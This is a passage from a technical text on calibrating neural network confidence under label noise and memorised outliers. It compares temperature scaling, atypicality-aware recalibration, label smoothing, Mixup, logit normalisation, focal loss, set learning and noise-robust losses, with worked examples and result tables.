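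The table is weaker evidence about temperature scaling. An extremely high temperature makes all probabilities equal, so the best temperature can never give a higher loss than the one in the last column. In six of the nine rows the loss after scaling is higher, so the fitted temperatures in those rows were not the best ones. The loss also fell by 8% to 10% in every row, about what dividing the logits by 1.1 would achieve, so the search may have stopped too early each time. A properly fitted temperature would have lowered the loss much further in several rows, and might have lowered the ECE too.

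Changing the training itself made a larger difference. With Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples and their labels, ECE stayed below 0.18 in all nine cases.

### Fitted noise in narrow spikes

A model can fit a wrong label without changing its predictions on many new inputs. Theorists call overfitting benign if a model fits every noisy label and its test error still approaches the best possible value as the training data grow. Overfitting is tempered if the wrong labels raise test error by a limited amount, and catastrophic if the model ends up close to chance. The nearest-neighbour classifier is tempered because the share of inputs on which wrong labels decide its predictions doesn't shrink as the data grow.

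A weighted vote can be benign even though it fits every label. Each training example votes for its label with weight 1/r^d, where r is its distance from the new input and d is the number of dimensions. The classifier fits every label because the weight is infinite at the example itself. Suppose a cat labelled "dog" has 55 correctly labelled cats around it, all at a distance of about 1. "Dog" wins only where 1/r^d is greater than 55, which is a small ball around the outlier that fills 1/55, or 1.8%, of the ball of radius 1, in any number of dimensions. With 5,500 cats, it would fill less than 0.02%.

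If we use the share of votes as the probability, this classifier is fully confident about the outlier and much less confident a short distance away. With 55 cats, "dog" gets 99% or more in only 0.02% of the ball. Near the edge, "dog" gets about 1/56, the share of wrong labels. A model can therefore interpolate without being overconfident on most new inputs.

But benign overfitting doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence, because the theory is usually about test error. Suppose we turn the vote shares into logits and multiply the logits by ten. The predictions stay the same and the spikes are just as narrow, but an 80% confidence in "cat" becomes 99.9999%. A proof that fitted noise stays in narrow spikes therefore limits how often outliers change a prediction, but not how confident the model is outside the spikes.

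The theorem of Chidambaram and Ge applies to a real network only if the confident regions around its training points are wide enough. The theorem assumes that these regions together cover a fixed share of the overlap, as they do for nearest neighbours. If they shrank faster than the gaps between examples, the proof would no longer work. Testing random points around training images can't settle this, because a region can extend far from an image and still have negligible volume. Interpolating networks tend to reproduce label noise on new inputs, which suggests that their overfitting is tempered, at least in those experiments.

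### Atypical inputs at equal confidence

Inputs that resemble few training examples should be the hardest to give a reliable confidence. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, define the atypicality of an input x as

a(x) = −max_y log P(x | y).

Atypicality is high if an input x would be improbable in every class. The researchers estimated it by fitting a Gaussian distribution to each class's training examples, using the features in the network's last hidden layer. They then sorted test inputs by both atypicality and confidence.

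Among inputs classified with similar confidence, the network was less accurate on the atypical ones, and so more overconfident about them. A prediction of "cat" at 90% is therefore less reliable for a hairless cat than for a furred one. Dividing the test inputs into five equal groups by atypicality alone showed the same pattern. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.021 in the most typical fifth to 0.078 in the most atypical.

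They also proved a version of this result for two-class logistic regression. The inputs come from a d-dimensional standard Gaussian, and the true probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + e^−s), where the score s is a weighted sum of the features. The model has the correct form and learns its weights by minimising the logistic loss on n examples. Atypicality is half the squared distance from the centre of the data.

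The theorem assumes that n is large and that d/n and the true weights are small. Under these assumptions, if we sort inputs into equal groups by atypicality, the model is overconfident on average, and its overconfidence increases from each group to the next more atypical one. Overconfidence also increases as the number of training examples falls.

Distance from the centre matters because small errors in the model's weights have a larger effect on inputs with larger features. Suppose the model gives a typical input and an atypical one the same score of 2, which is 88.1% confidence. The true score is equally likely to be 1.5 or 2.5 for the typical input, and 0.5 or 3.5 for the atypical one. The errors average out to zero in the scores but not in the probabilities, because lowering the score reduces the probability more than raising it by the same amount increases it. The average true probability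 is 87.1% for the typical input and 79.7% for the atypical one, so the model is overconfident by about 1 point and 8 points respectively.

This overconfidence doesn't require a memorised outlier. The theorem covers models with many more training examples than weights, which can't fit each label separately, and their overconfidence comes from estimating the weights with limited data. A deep network may be overconfident on atypical test inputs for the same reason, or because its features describe them poorly. To test directly whether fitted outliers cause this overconfidence, one could train networks with and without particular outliers and compare their confidence on test inputs similar to those outliers, as Feldman and Zhang did for accuracy.

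### A correction that depends on atypicality

When Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each atypicality group, the more atypical groups needed higher temperatures. They therefore replaced the single temperature with a function of atypicality. Their method, atypicality-aware recalibration, changes the probability p_j of class j to p′_j according to

log p′_j = φ(a(x)) log p_j + S_j + constant,

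where φ(a) = c₀ + c₁a + c₂a² and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The factor φ works like one divided by a temperature. In the two-group example above, it should be about 0.64 for the clear pictures and 0.04 for the overlapping ones. The term S_j raises or lowers class j for all inputs, so unlike temperature scaling the method can also change the predicted class.

There are only three parameters plus one per class, or 1,003 for ImageNet. The developers fit them by minimising cross-entropy on held-out data. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used half of each test set for fitting and measured ECE on the other half, repeating the split ten times.

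| Network and data | Typical fifth, uncorrected | Typical fifth, one temperature | Typical fifth, atypicality-aware | Atypical fifth, uncorrected | Atypical fifth, one temperature | Atypical fifth, atypicality-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.078 | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.084 | 0.037 | 0.026 |
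| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.065 | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.142 | 0.073 | 0.041 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.371 | 0.105 | 0.109 |

A single temperature reduced ECE in the most atypical fifth in all six cases, but raised it in the most typical fifth in four of them. The temperature that suits the average input is too high for inputs whose confidence was already about right. The new method avoided most of this increase on every dataset except CIFAR-100, and it reduced ECE further in the atypical fifth on ImageNet, MultiNLI and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it did no better than a single temperature in either group, and an ECE of 0.109 for the atypical inputs is still high.

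The method also helped on a medical task with nine classes of skin condition. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared it with using one temperature for everyone and with using a separate temperature for each group of skin tones. Without using the skin-tone labels, their method reached 69% accuracy in its worst group, higher than the 63% the other two methods reached in their best group. ECE in its worst group was 0.072, close to the 0.062 in the other methods' best group. The separate temperatures may have been poorly fitted because the samples were small, since only 131 held-out pictures had an unknown skin tone and 555 belonged to the two darkest types.

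Rescaling by atypicality helps only if atypicality separates inputs that need different corrections. A blurred animal halfway between a cat and a fox can be close to many training examples of both. If the network has memorised the labels of those examples and is 99% confident about the picture, the picture will still count as typical, and rescaling will leave that confidence almost unchanged.

### Can overconfidence make correction easier?

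Developers can also prevent high confidence during training. But Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) argue in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* that this may remove information that a later correction needs. They trained a ResNet-32 on three image sets and a smaller convolutional network on the 20 Newsgroups text dataset. They compared plain cross-entropy with three methods that discourage confidence: label smoothing (which uses soft labels), a penalty on the size of the logits, and focal loss (which gives less weight to examples the network already fits). Each cell shows ECE before and after temperature scaling.

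| Data set | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.030 → 0.007 | 0.018 → 0.014 | 0.019 → 0.012 | 0.010 → 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.064 → 0.010 | 0.027 → 0.025 | 0.029 → 0.027 | 0.030 → 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.195 → 0.014 | 0.023 → 0.014 | 0.081 → 0.039 | 0.023 → 0.021 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.208 → 0.031 | 0.059 → 0.052 | 0.133 → 0.027 | 0.038 → 0.038 |

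Cross-entropy had the highest ECE on every data set before scaling. After scaling, it had the lowest on SVHN and CIFAR-10, tied with label smoothing on CIFAR-100, and had the second lowest, after the logit penalty, on 20 Newsgroups.

Wang and colleagues explain this by looking at when the network learned each training example, defined as the epoch after which it always classified that example correctly. With cross-entropy, the highest logits covered a wide range, and examples learned early differed from those learned late. Label smoothing and the logit penalty compressed the logits into a narrow range in which easy and hard examples looked alike. A temperature can widen this range, but it can't restore the lost differences. The regularised networks' average confidence was close to their accuracy, yet they were overconfident on low-confidence inputs.

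A weakness of the comparison is that Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each regularisation method by its ECE on the test data before scaling. This favours the methods before scaling but may disadvantage them afterwards, when a weaker setting might have worked better. However, Wang and colleagues also tried several strengths of label smoothing with the best possible temperature at each epoch. Stronger smoothing gave a higher ECE, which began to rise earlier in training.

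They then tested a loss that does the opposite of focal loss, giving more weight to examples the network already fits. It generally made the networks more overconfident, but after temperature scaling, ECE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was lower than with cross-entropy. On 20 Newsgroups, a mild form of ordinary focal loss gave the best result, so which loss makes a network's confidence easiest to correct depends on the data.

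These results seem to conflict with those of Chidambaram and Ge, whose networks had an ECE of 0.226 on CIFAR-10 after scaling, against 0.010 here, but the training differed. Chidambaram and Ge used no extra regularisation, and they attribute the difference from earlier studies to this. Their temperatures were also poorly fitted. Wang and colleagues measured only ECE, which can be low even when confidence is wrong for every group of inputs. Rescaling can correct high confidence if the logits still differ between reliable and unreliable predictions, but it cannot separate memorised inputs from ordinary ones when the network gives both the same logits.

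### When the held-out labels are wrong

Wrong labels in the held-out data, as in Khan and Misri's 2026 runs, can make the fitted temperature too high. The size of this effect is easy to calculate if the errors are random. Suppose each label has a probability ε of being replaced by one of the other k − 1 classes. A network with true accuracy A then agrees with a share

B = (1 − ε)A + ε(1 − A)/(k − 1)

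of the held-out labels. With ten classes, 20% wrong labels and 90% true accuracy, B is 72.2%. Temperature scaling would then make a network with the same confidence in every prediction underconfident by about 18 points.

If we know ε, we can solve this equation for A. We can also correct the loss used to fit the temperature. For each class j, we replace the network's probability p_j with the probability that the noisy label would be j,

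q_j = (1 − ε)p_j + ε(1 − p_j)/(k − 1),

and choose the temperature that minimises −log q for the recorded labels. In the example, the lowest loss then occurs at 90% confidence, because a 90% chance of the true class implies a 72.2% chance of the recorded one. The network's original probabilities p are the ones to use on new inputs.

This correction is sensitive to how the label errors are distributed. Suppose there are two classes and 20% of the held-out labels are wrong, with most of the errors on hard inputs. In the easy half of the data, 5% of the labels are wrong and the network is 95% accurate. In the hard half, 35% are wrong and it is 65% accurate. If the network's mistakes are independent of the label errors within each half, it agrees with 90.5% of the labels in the easy half and 54.5% in the hard half, or 72.5% overall. With ε = 20%, the formula gives an accuracy of 87.5%, but the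 true accuracy is 80%. A network corrected with this formula would be overconfident by 7.5 points. For the easy half alone, the formula with the same ε gives an impossible accuracy of 117.5%.

Checking the held-out labels by hand avoids this problem and takes far less work than checking the whole training set. Temperature scaling fits only one number, and Wang and colleagues found that a small held-out set was enough for a low ECE. Their smallest sets had 1,000 images or 200 newsgroup posts. Atypicality-aware recalibration needs more checked labels because it fits a parameter for every class and also fits how the correction changes for rare inputs. The labels of rare inputs are often the hardest to verify.

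## Training that asks for less than full confidence

Developers can try to keep a network's confidence from rising too high during training, instead of correcting it afterwards. Several methods keep every example in the training set, including the mislabelled ones, but reduce how much the training loss falls as the network becomes certain of the recorded labels.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces each hard label with a soft one. With K classes and a smoothing factor α, the target is 1 − α for the recorded label and α/(K − 1) for each other class. The gradient of cross-entropy is still the predicted probability minus the target, so it reaches zero when the recorded label has a probability of exactly 1 − α. This happens at a margin of

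m = log((1 − α)(K − 1)/α).

For α = 0.05, the lowest loss is always at a probability of 95%, but the margin depends on the number of classes that share the other 5%:

| Classes | Margin at the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 |

Beyond this margin the loss rises again, so the endless growth of the logits under hard labels stops.

Smoothing hardly changes the gradient for an outlier that the network hasn't fitted yet. For the cat photograph labelled "dog", with logits of 4, 1 and 0, the gradient on the dog logit is −0.903 instead of −0.953. Training still raises the predicted probability of "dog", but it stops at 95%, when the dog logit is 3.6 above each of the others.

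That 95% is exactly right for a picture if the classes are equally common, 5% of the labels are wrong at random, and nothing else in the training set helps to classify it. The recorded label then has a 95% chance of being correct, and the other classes are equally likely. A hairless cat may come close to this. But smoothing applies the same α to every example, so ordinary cats get the 95% target too. It is far too high for one labelled "dog", because thousands of other cat pictures are evidence against that label, and slightly too low for one labelled "cat".

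*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) compared hard labels with smoothing at α = 0.05 on eleven combinations of network and data set. Smoothing lowered ECE in ten of them, but after temperature scaling the smoothed networks had the higher ECE in all eleven. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that smoothing makes later correction harder.

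On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, smoothing lowered the best temperature from 1.4 to 0.7, so the network went from overconfident to underconfident. The ECE barely changed, from 0.153 to 0.152, because it doesn't distinguish between the two. Test error fell from 49.8% to 47.1%.

### How smoothing limits the damage from wrong labels

*Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2023) examines how memorising wrong labels affects a network's features, the values in its last hidden layer. Late in training, the features of all training examples with the same label gather near a single point, an effect called neural collapse. A cat picture mislabelled "dog" starts out near the other cats because it looks like them, and the network has to move it to the dogs. Since no general pattern sets this picture apart, the weight changes that move it also scatter the features of new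 pictures.

The researchers gave between 2.5% and 40% of the training examples a random label, then trained networks with nine hidden layers on two classes at a time from four image collections. They measured memorisation as the distance between the features of the corrupted training examples and the average features of test examples from the same true class. They measured dilation as the spread of the test features within each class, relative to the distance between classes.

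Dilation rose roughly linearly with memorisation, except when memorisation was large. Networks trained with hard labels and with smoothed labels followed the same line, so a given amount of memorisation did the same damage under both. But the networks trained with smoothed labels memorised less at the same noise level. They were also more accurate on all four datasets, except at the lowest noise levels on CIFAR-10.

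The memorisation-dilation model assumes this pattern. It treats the features as free variables, but requires dilation to be at least proportional to the distance the network moves the mislabelled examples. With hard labels, a larger margin always lowers an example's loss, which favours moving it further. With two classes and the smoothing used in the experiments, the loss is lowest at a margin of 2.9, and moving a mislabelled example beyond that raises it. Nguyen and colleagues prove that smoothing improves generalisation in this model. Their experiments measure features and accuracy, so they don't show how much of the gain carries over to calibration.

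### Errors that are harder to rank

Many users need confidence mainly to decide which predictions to check by hand. For that, wrong predictions should have lower confidence than correct ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this, since a network with the same confidence in every prediction can be perfectly calibrated.

Smoothing can make the ranking worse. Compared with hard labels, it pushes the recorded label's logit down by adding α to its gradient, and pushes every other logit up by subtracting α/(K − 1) from its gradient. The network's highest logit therefore goes down when its prediction matches the label and slightly up when it doesn't. With ten classes and α = 0.05, the average extra downward push on the highest logit is 0.047 for a group of examples where 95% of predictions match the label, but only 0.025 for a group where 55% match. Smoothing therefore lowers the highest logit more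 in the more reliable group, which brings the two groups closer together.

Measurements by Mukhoti and colleagues give indirect support. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested how well the entropy of the predictions (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) separated ordinary test pictures from pictures of house numbers or heavily corrupted pictures. Label smoothing separated them less well than hard labels in three of four cases. For a Wide ResNet, the chance that a house-number picture had higher entropy than an ordinary test picture fell from 96.8% with hard labels to 84.6% with smoothing. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) cites an observation by Fei Zhu and colleagues that models trained with calibration methods are poor at identifying their own errors.

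### Labels from several annotators

Developers can ask several people to label each picture and use the share who chose each class as its target, instead of choosing one α for the whole data set. For the blurred photograph that nine of ten annotators called "cat", the loss is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 90%. This holds even if the network can isolate the picture, because the picture's target includes the disagreement. With ten annotators, one person's mistake shifts the target by only ten percentage points instead of reversing it.

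Building targets from annotators' labels takes many judgements per picture, because a small group will often agree unanimously, which makes the target a hard label again. If each annotator independently has a 90% chance of writing "cat", three annotators all write "cat" 73% of the time, and ten do so 35% of the time. Peterson and colleagues (2019) collected about 50 judgements for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, in a data set called CIFAR-10H. At that rate, the 50,000 training pictures would need about 2.5 million judgements.

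More annotators don't help when they all make the same mistake. Fifty non-experts might all call the sidewinder in ImageNet a horned viper, and the soft label would then train the model to be nearly certain of the wrong species. Soft labels also don't help with a picture of a teapot when the only classes are cat, dog and fox, because the model should abstain.

### Mixup

Mixup creates soft labels by blending examples. It draws two training examples, i and j, and a number λ between 0 and 1, and trains the network on the input λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j with the target λt_i + (1 − λ)t_j. If a picture of a cat mislabelled "dog" makes up 70% of a blend and a picture of a fox makes up the other 30%, the target is 70% "dog" and 30% "fox". The network almost never trains on the outlier unblended, and the target for a blend containing it is 100% "dog" only when the other picture is also labelled "dog".

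Blending can also add evidence from the outlier's neighbours. Suppose pictures varied along a single line, with the cat mislabelled "dog" at 0 and correctly labelled cats at −2, −1, 1 and 2. An equal blend of the cats at −1 and 1 falls at 0 and has a target of 100% "cat". If every pair of different examples and every λ are equally likely, the targets right next to the outlier average 51% "dog" and 49% "cat". With three cats on each side, the share of "dog" drops to 42%, and the prediction with the lowest loss is "cat".

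Chidambaram and Ge also proved that minimising a loss modelled on Mixup can give reasonably good calibration in the overlapping-class problems where temperature scaling fails. This is consistent with their label-noise experiments, in which Mixup had low ECE.

The averaging on the line is much weaker for real pictures because, with thousands of pixel values, a blend of two cat pictures hardly ever lands close to a third picture. The target for "dog" still declines gradually between the outlier and a correctly labelled cat, and is 75% a quarter of the way along. The same blending also lowers the confidence required on correctly labelled pictures, so Mixup can make a network underconfident if its classes hardly overlap.

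### Fixing the size of the logits

Logit normalisation leaves the labels alone and removes one way of becoming certain. If z is the vector of logits and ‖z‖ its length, the loss is

L = −log [exp(s·z_y/‖z‖) / Σ_k exp(s·z_k/‖z‖)],

where s is a constant. Making all the logits larger no longer changes the loss, so the network can lower it only by changing the direction of the vector, meaning the relative sizes of the logits.

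Wei and colleagues proved that with K classes this loss can't fall below log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−2s)). For s = 1 and ten classes that bound is 0.80, and the highest probability the network can actually reach in the loss is 24%. Such a low limit makes training difficult, and for CIFAR-10 they used s = 25, which puts the limit so close to 100% that it hardly matters. A network can still memorise the cat labelled "dog", since a probability of 99% requires only about a quarter of the largest possible difference between the dog component and the others.

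The effect on confidence comes mostly at test time, when the network uses its raw logits instead of the normalised ones. On CIFAR-10, the raw logit vectors had an average length of 1.5, compared with 12.8 under ordinary cross-entropy. A vector of ten logits with length 1.5 can't give any class a probability above about 35%.

| Data set | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, logit normalisation | After scaling, cross-entropy | After scaling, logit normalisation |
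|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 0.670 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.117 | 0.705 | 0.022 | 0.017 |

Without temperature scaling, the normalised network is severely underconfident. On CIFAR-10 it is right about 95% of the time, but its average confidence is about 28%. After scaling, it is slightly better calibrated than the ordinary network, with nearly the same accuracy.

The larger benefit is on unfamiliar inputs. With a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures, the average share of unfamiliar pictures accepted across six collections fell from 49.5% to 15.7%. A penalty on the length of the logits also shortened them, but to about the same length for both kinds of picture, and the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted rose to 57.6%.

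### Typicalness-aware learning

*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* attributes overconfidence to atypical examples whose labels describe them poorly. Its example is a picture of a human body with a horse's head, labelled "horse". A person might give "horse" and "human" about 50% each, but the network gives "horse" 95%. Logit normalisation doesn't solve this, because the network can still turn the direction of the logits fully towards "horse".

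The method scores how typical each example is during training. It computes the mean and the variance of the example's features and keeps a list of these two values for the last 20,000 correctly classified training examples. If d is the distance from a new example to the closest entry in the list, its typicalness is

τ = 1 − (d − d_min)/(d_max − d_min),

where d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest distances in the current batch. The most typical example in a batch therefore gets 1 and the least typical gets 0, however unusual the batch is as a whole.

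The typicalness then sets the length of the logit vector in a normalised loss, L_TAL. The length is T = 10 + 90(1 − τ), so it is 10 for the most typical examples and 100 for the least typical. With two classes, a probability of 99% requires a difference of 0.46 between the two components of the direction at T = 10, but only 0.046 at T = 100. The direction for an atypical example therefore has to lean only slightly towards its label. The full loss is

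L = τ·L_TAL + (1 − τ)·L_CE,

where L_CE is ordinary cross-entropy. For very atypical examples nearly all the weight is on cross-entropy, which the network can lower by making the logits longer. At test time that length doesn't count, because the method uses the predicted class's component of the direction as its confidence. This value isn't a probability, so it would need a further conversion before anyone could check its calibration.

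The typicalness score does not depend on the example's recorded label. An ordinary-looking cat labelled "dog" can have ordinary features and a typicalness near 1, in which case the loss pushes its direction strongly towards "dog". The method is therefore better suited to unusual images than to ordinary images with the wrong label.

The main tests measure how well confidence ranks errors. The measure removes the least confident predictions first, records the error rate among those that remain, and averages it over all shares kept. One version uses only CIFAR-100 test pictures, and the other adds an equal number of house numbers, all of which count as errors. These are the results for a 110-layer ResNet, where FMFP is an earlier method that averages the weights during training and favours solutions that small weight changes hardly affect:

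| Method | Average error, CIFAR-100 only | Average error, with house numbers | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 10.0% | 37.6% | 72.0% |
| Logit normalisation | 12.6% | 35.7% | 70.3% |
| Typicalness-aware | 9.1% | 34.8% | 72.5% |
| FMFP | 7.0% | 34.5% | 75.2% |
| Typicalness-aware with FMFP | 7.3% | 32.1% | 75.6% |

Typicalness-aware learning improved on cross-entropy in both tests, while logit normalisation made the network worse at ranking errors on familiar pictures. The paper's claimed gain of more than 5% over the best earlier method seems to refer to typicalness-aware learning combined with FMFP. On the test with house numbers, the combination's average error was 7%, 4% and 6% lower than FMFP's for three convolutional networks, but typicalness-aware learning by itself did worse than FMFP for all three. When the test used only CIFAR-100, even the combination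 did worse than FMFP.

The ablations, which remove parts of the method, don't isolate the proposed cause. Replacing a fixed length with one that depends on typicalness, while keeping cross-entropy in the loss, lowered the average error from 10.0% to 9.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 36.3% to 35.1% with house numbers. This suggests that varying the length helps a little. Showing that the benefit comes from atypical examples would also require a control that shuffles the scores among examples. The paper has no test with known wrong labels, which could show whether imperfect labels are to blame, and it reports no ECE.

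### Focal loss

Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network fits an example:

L = −(1 − p)^γ log p,

where p is the probability of the recorded label and γ is a constant, often 3. It gives relatively more weight to hard examples, which sounds like the opposite of what a data set with outliers needs. The table compares its pull on the margin with that of cross-entropy, for two classes and γ = 3.

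| Probability of the recorded label | Pull, cross-entropy | Pull, focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | 0.982 | 1.135 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0004 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00000004 |

Focal loss pulls slightly harder on an outlier at 1.8% than cross-entropy does. That pull is nearly three million times as strong as the pull on a fitted example at 98.2%, compared with 55 times under cross-entropy. But calibration improves because of the bottom rows of the table, where more certainty barely lowers the loss. Late in training, the margin grows only a quarter as fast on the logarithmic time scale as it does under cross-entropy. Going from 99% to 99.9% on one example therefore takes about 10,000 times as many steps as reaching 99% did, instead of ten times as many. Unlike label smoothing, focal loss has no minimum at a finite margin, so it slows the approach to certainty without setting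 a limit.

Focal loss also lowers confidence when the network can't isolate an outlier. If the 55 correctly labelled cats and one outlier all get the same logits, training settles at about 75% "cat" instead of the 98.2% it reaches with cross-entropy, because the gradients from the 55 cats shrink faster as confidence rises. Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule, and its bias towards lower confidence can offset overconfidence from other causes, but it can also leave a network badly underconfident.

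Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. After epoch 150, its test loss rose only on images it misclassified, and its expected calibration error (ECE) also increased. The network was becoming more confident in its mistakes. With focal loss, the loss on misclassified images rose much less.

They then compared losses on several data sets, setting γ to 5 when the model gave an example's label a probability below 20% and to 3 otherwise. Arrows show ECE before and after temperature scaling. SST is a set of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative.

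| Data set | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Focal loss | Test error, cross-entropy | Test error, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-50) | 0.044 → 0.014 | 0.030 → 0.017 | 0.016 → 0.010 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-50) | 0.175 → 0.034 | 0.078 → 0.040 | 0.045 → 0.020 | 23.3% | 23.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.153 → 0.055 | 0.152 → 0.065 | 0.018 → 0.018 | 49.8% | 49.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.179 → 0.024 | 0.048 → 0.025 | 0.069 → 0.022 | 26.7% | 28.0% |
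| SST | 0.074 → 0.026 | 0.048 → 0.041 | 0.092 → 0.018 | 12.9% | 12.8% |

Before temperature scaling, focal loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in ten of eleven combinations of network and data set. The exception was SST, where the best temperature for focal loss was 0.7, a sign of underconfidence. With focal loss, accuracy changed little on the image data sets but fell by more than a percentage point on 20 Newsgroups.

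Focal loss also had the lower ECE after scaling in all eleven cases, though several of the differences on CIFAR-10 were tiny. Wang and colleagues found the reverse on all four of their data sets, but the way they chose the strength of focal loss may have put it at a disadvantage. Neither group added wrong labels, so their results show how focal loss affects overconfidence in general but not how it handles outliers.

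Stopping cross-entropy training early is a simpler way to avoid the late rise in ECE. When Mukhoti and colleagues picked the epoch with the lowest ECE on validation data, calibration improved, but test error was significantly higher. Focal loss gave better accuracy and lower ECE than cross-entropy under each of the three stopping rules they tried.

### Learning from sets

Muttenthaler, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2023), in *Set Learning for Accurate and Calibrated Models*, introduced odd-k-out learning, which trains a network to predict the class that appears twice in a set of examples. Each training step uses a set with two examples of one class and one example from each of k other classes. The network computes logits for each example separately and adds them up. The loss is the negative log probability of the pair's class, computed from the summed logits. At test time, the network classifies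 single examples as usual.

A proof for a problem with only three possible inputs shows what this does to isolated examples. Suppose almost all the training data are copies of one blurred picture, half labelled "cat" and half "dog". The few remaining examples are split equally between picture A, always labelled "cat", and picture B, always labelled "dog". In data this noisy, the labels of A and B may well be wrong, but cross-entropy pushes the network to 100% confidence in both because no other example contradicts them.

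With k = 1, each set has three members. The blurred picture ends up with a margin of zero, because its labels are evenly split. Now take the sets that contain A and two copies of the blurred picture. The summed margin is always A's own margin, but the right answer depends on A's place in the set:

| A's place | Class of the pair |
|---|---|
| First member of the pair | cat |
| Second member of the pair | cat |
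| Odd one out | dog |

The three cases are equally likely. If the network gives A a probability p of being a cat, the total loss over the three cases is −2 log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 2/3. Sets with two or more rare pictures become negligible as A and B become rarer, so the network gives A a 2/3 probability of being a cat and B a 2/3 probability of being a dog.

This number comes from the structure of the sets and doesn't depend on how reliable the labels are. If 99% of the labels on such rare pictures are correct, as they might be for hairless cats in a carefully checked collection, a confidence of 67% is 32 points too low. It is 15 points too low if 82% are correct, and too high if only half are. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that a few examples may describe a whole region accurately, but argue that it is often better to err towards uncertainty in safety-critical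 uses.

The result also depends on the other members of the set being uninformative. Suppose instead that the network has fitted the ordinary cats and dogs, each with a margin a in favour of its label, and can isolate one cat labelled "dog". When this outlier is in the pair, the other dog and the odd cat cancel out, so only the outlier's own margin favours the right answer. When it is the odd one out, the two cats in the pair outweigh it. Minimising the loss over the three places gives:

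| Margin of the ordinary examples | Their confidence | Confidence in the outlier's wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 88% | 92% |
| 4 | 98% | 99% |

As the network's confidence on ordinary pictures approaches certainty, so does its confidence in the memorised error. This fits another result in the paper, that logits can still grow without limit under odd-k-out learning. The method therefore protects against isolated errors mainly when most of the data are ambiguous, and much less when the data are clean apart from a few wrong labels.

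The experiments used small training sets and training sets in which three classes made up 90% of the examples. Averaged over training sets of different sizes, accuracy on balanced CIFAR-10 rose from 55.8% with cross-entropy to 57.6% with this method. On unbalanced MNIST it rose from 78.2% to 85.7%, while drawing all classes equally often with ordinary cross-entropy gave 81.4%. The method had the lowest ECE on every data set except CIFAR-100, where equal sampling with label smoothing did slightly better. The added computation is modest, since computation per training step grows in proportion to the size of the set. But the researchers did not add wrong labels to any of these data sets, so the evidence for how the method treats mislabelled examples is theoretical.

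## Training that lets the model discount, decline or drop an example

Label smoothing, Mixup and focal loss train the network to be less confident, but it still has to fit every example to some degree. Other methods let it leave some examples unfitted, by using a loss that gives less weight to improbable labels, adding an extra output for abstaining, or removing suspect examples from the training set.

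### Losses that discount improbable labels

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed the loss

L = (1 − p^q)/q,

where p is the probability of the recorded label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, which is half the mean absolute error between the network's probabilities and the hard label. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, but with q = 0.7 no example can add more than 1.43 to the loss.

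The derivative of L with respect to p is −p^(q−1), and the derivative of p with respect to the logit of class k is p(t_k − p_k), where t_k is the target. Multiplying the two gives

∂L/∂z_k = p^q (p_k − t_k).

The gradient of generalised cross-entropy is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, so an improbable label has less influence. Martinez and Stiefelhagen's damped loss instead multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by a power of 1/(1 − log p). The table shows the pull on the margin with two classes, using q = 0.7 for generalised cross-entropy and a power of 1.5 for the damped loss.

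| Margin | Probability of the recorded label | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | Damped loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.027 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.059 | 0.087 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.308 | 0.227 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Under generalised cross-entropy, the outlier at a margin of −4 pulls about three times as hard as a fitted example at +4, compared with 55 times under cross-entropy. Its pull gets stronger as its margin rises towards zero, so a network that can isolate the outlier can still memorise it. Moving it from −4 to 0 takes about five times as long as under cross-entropy.

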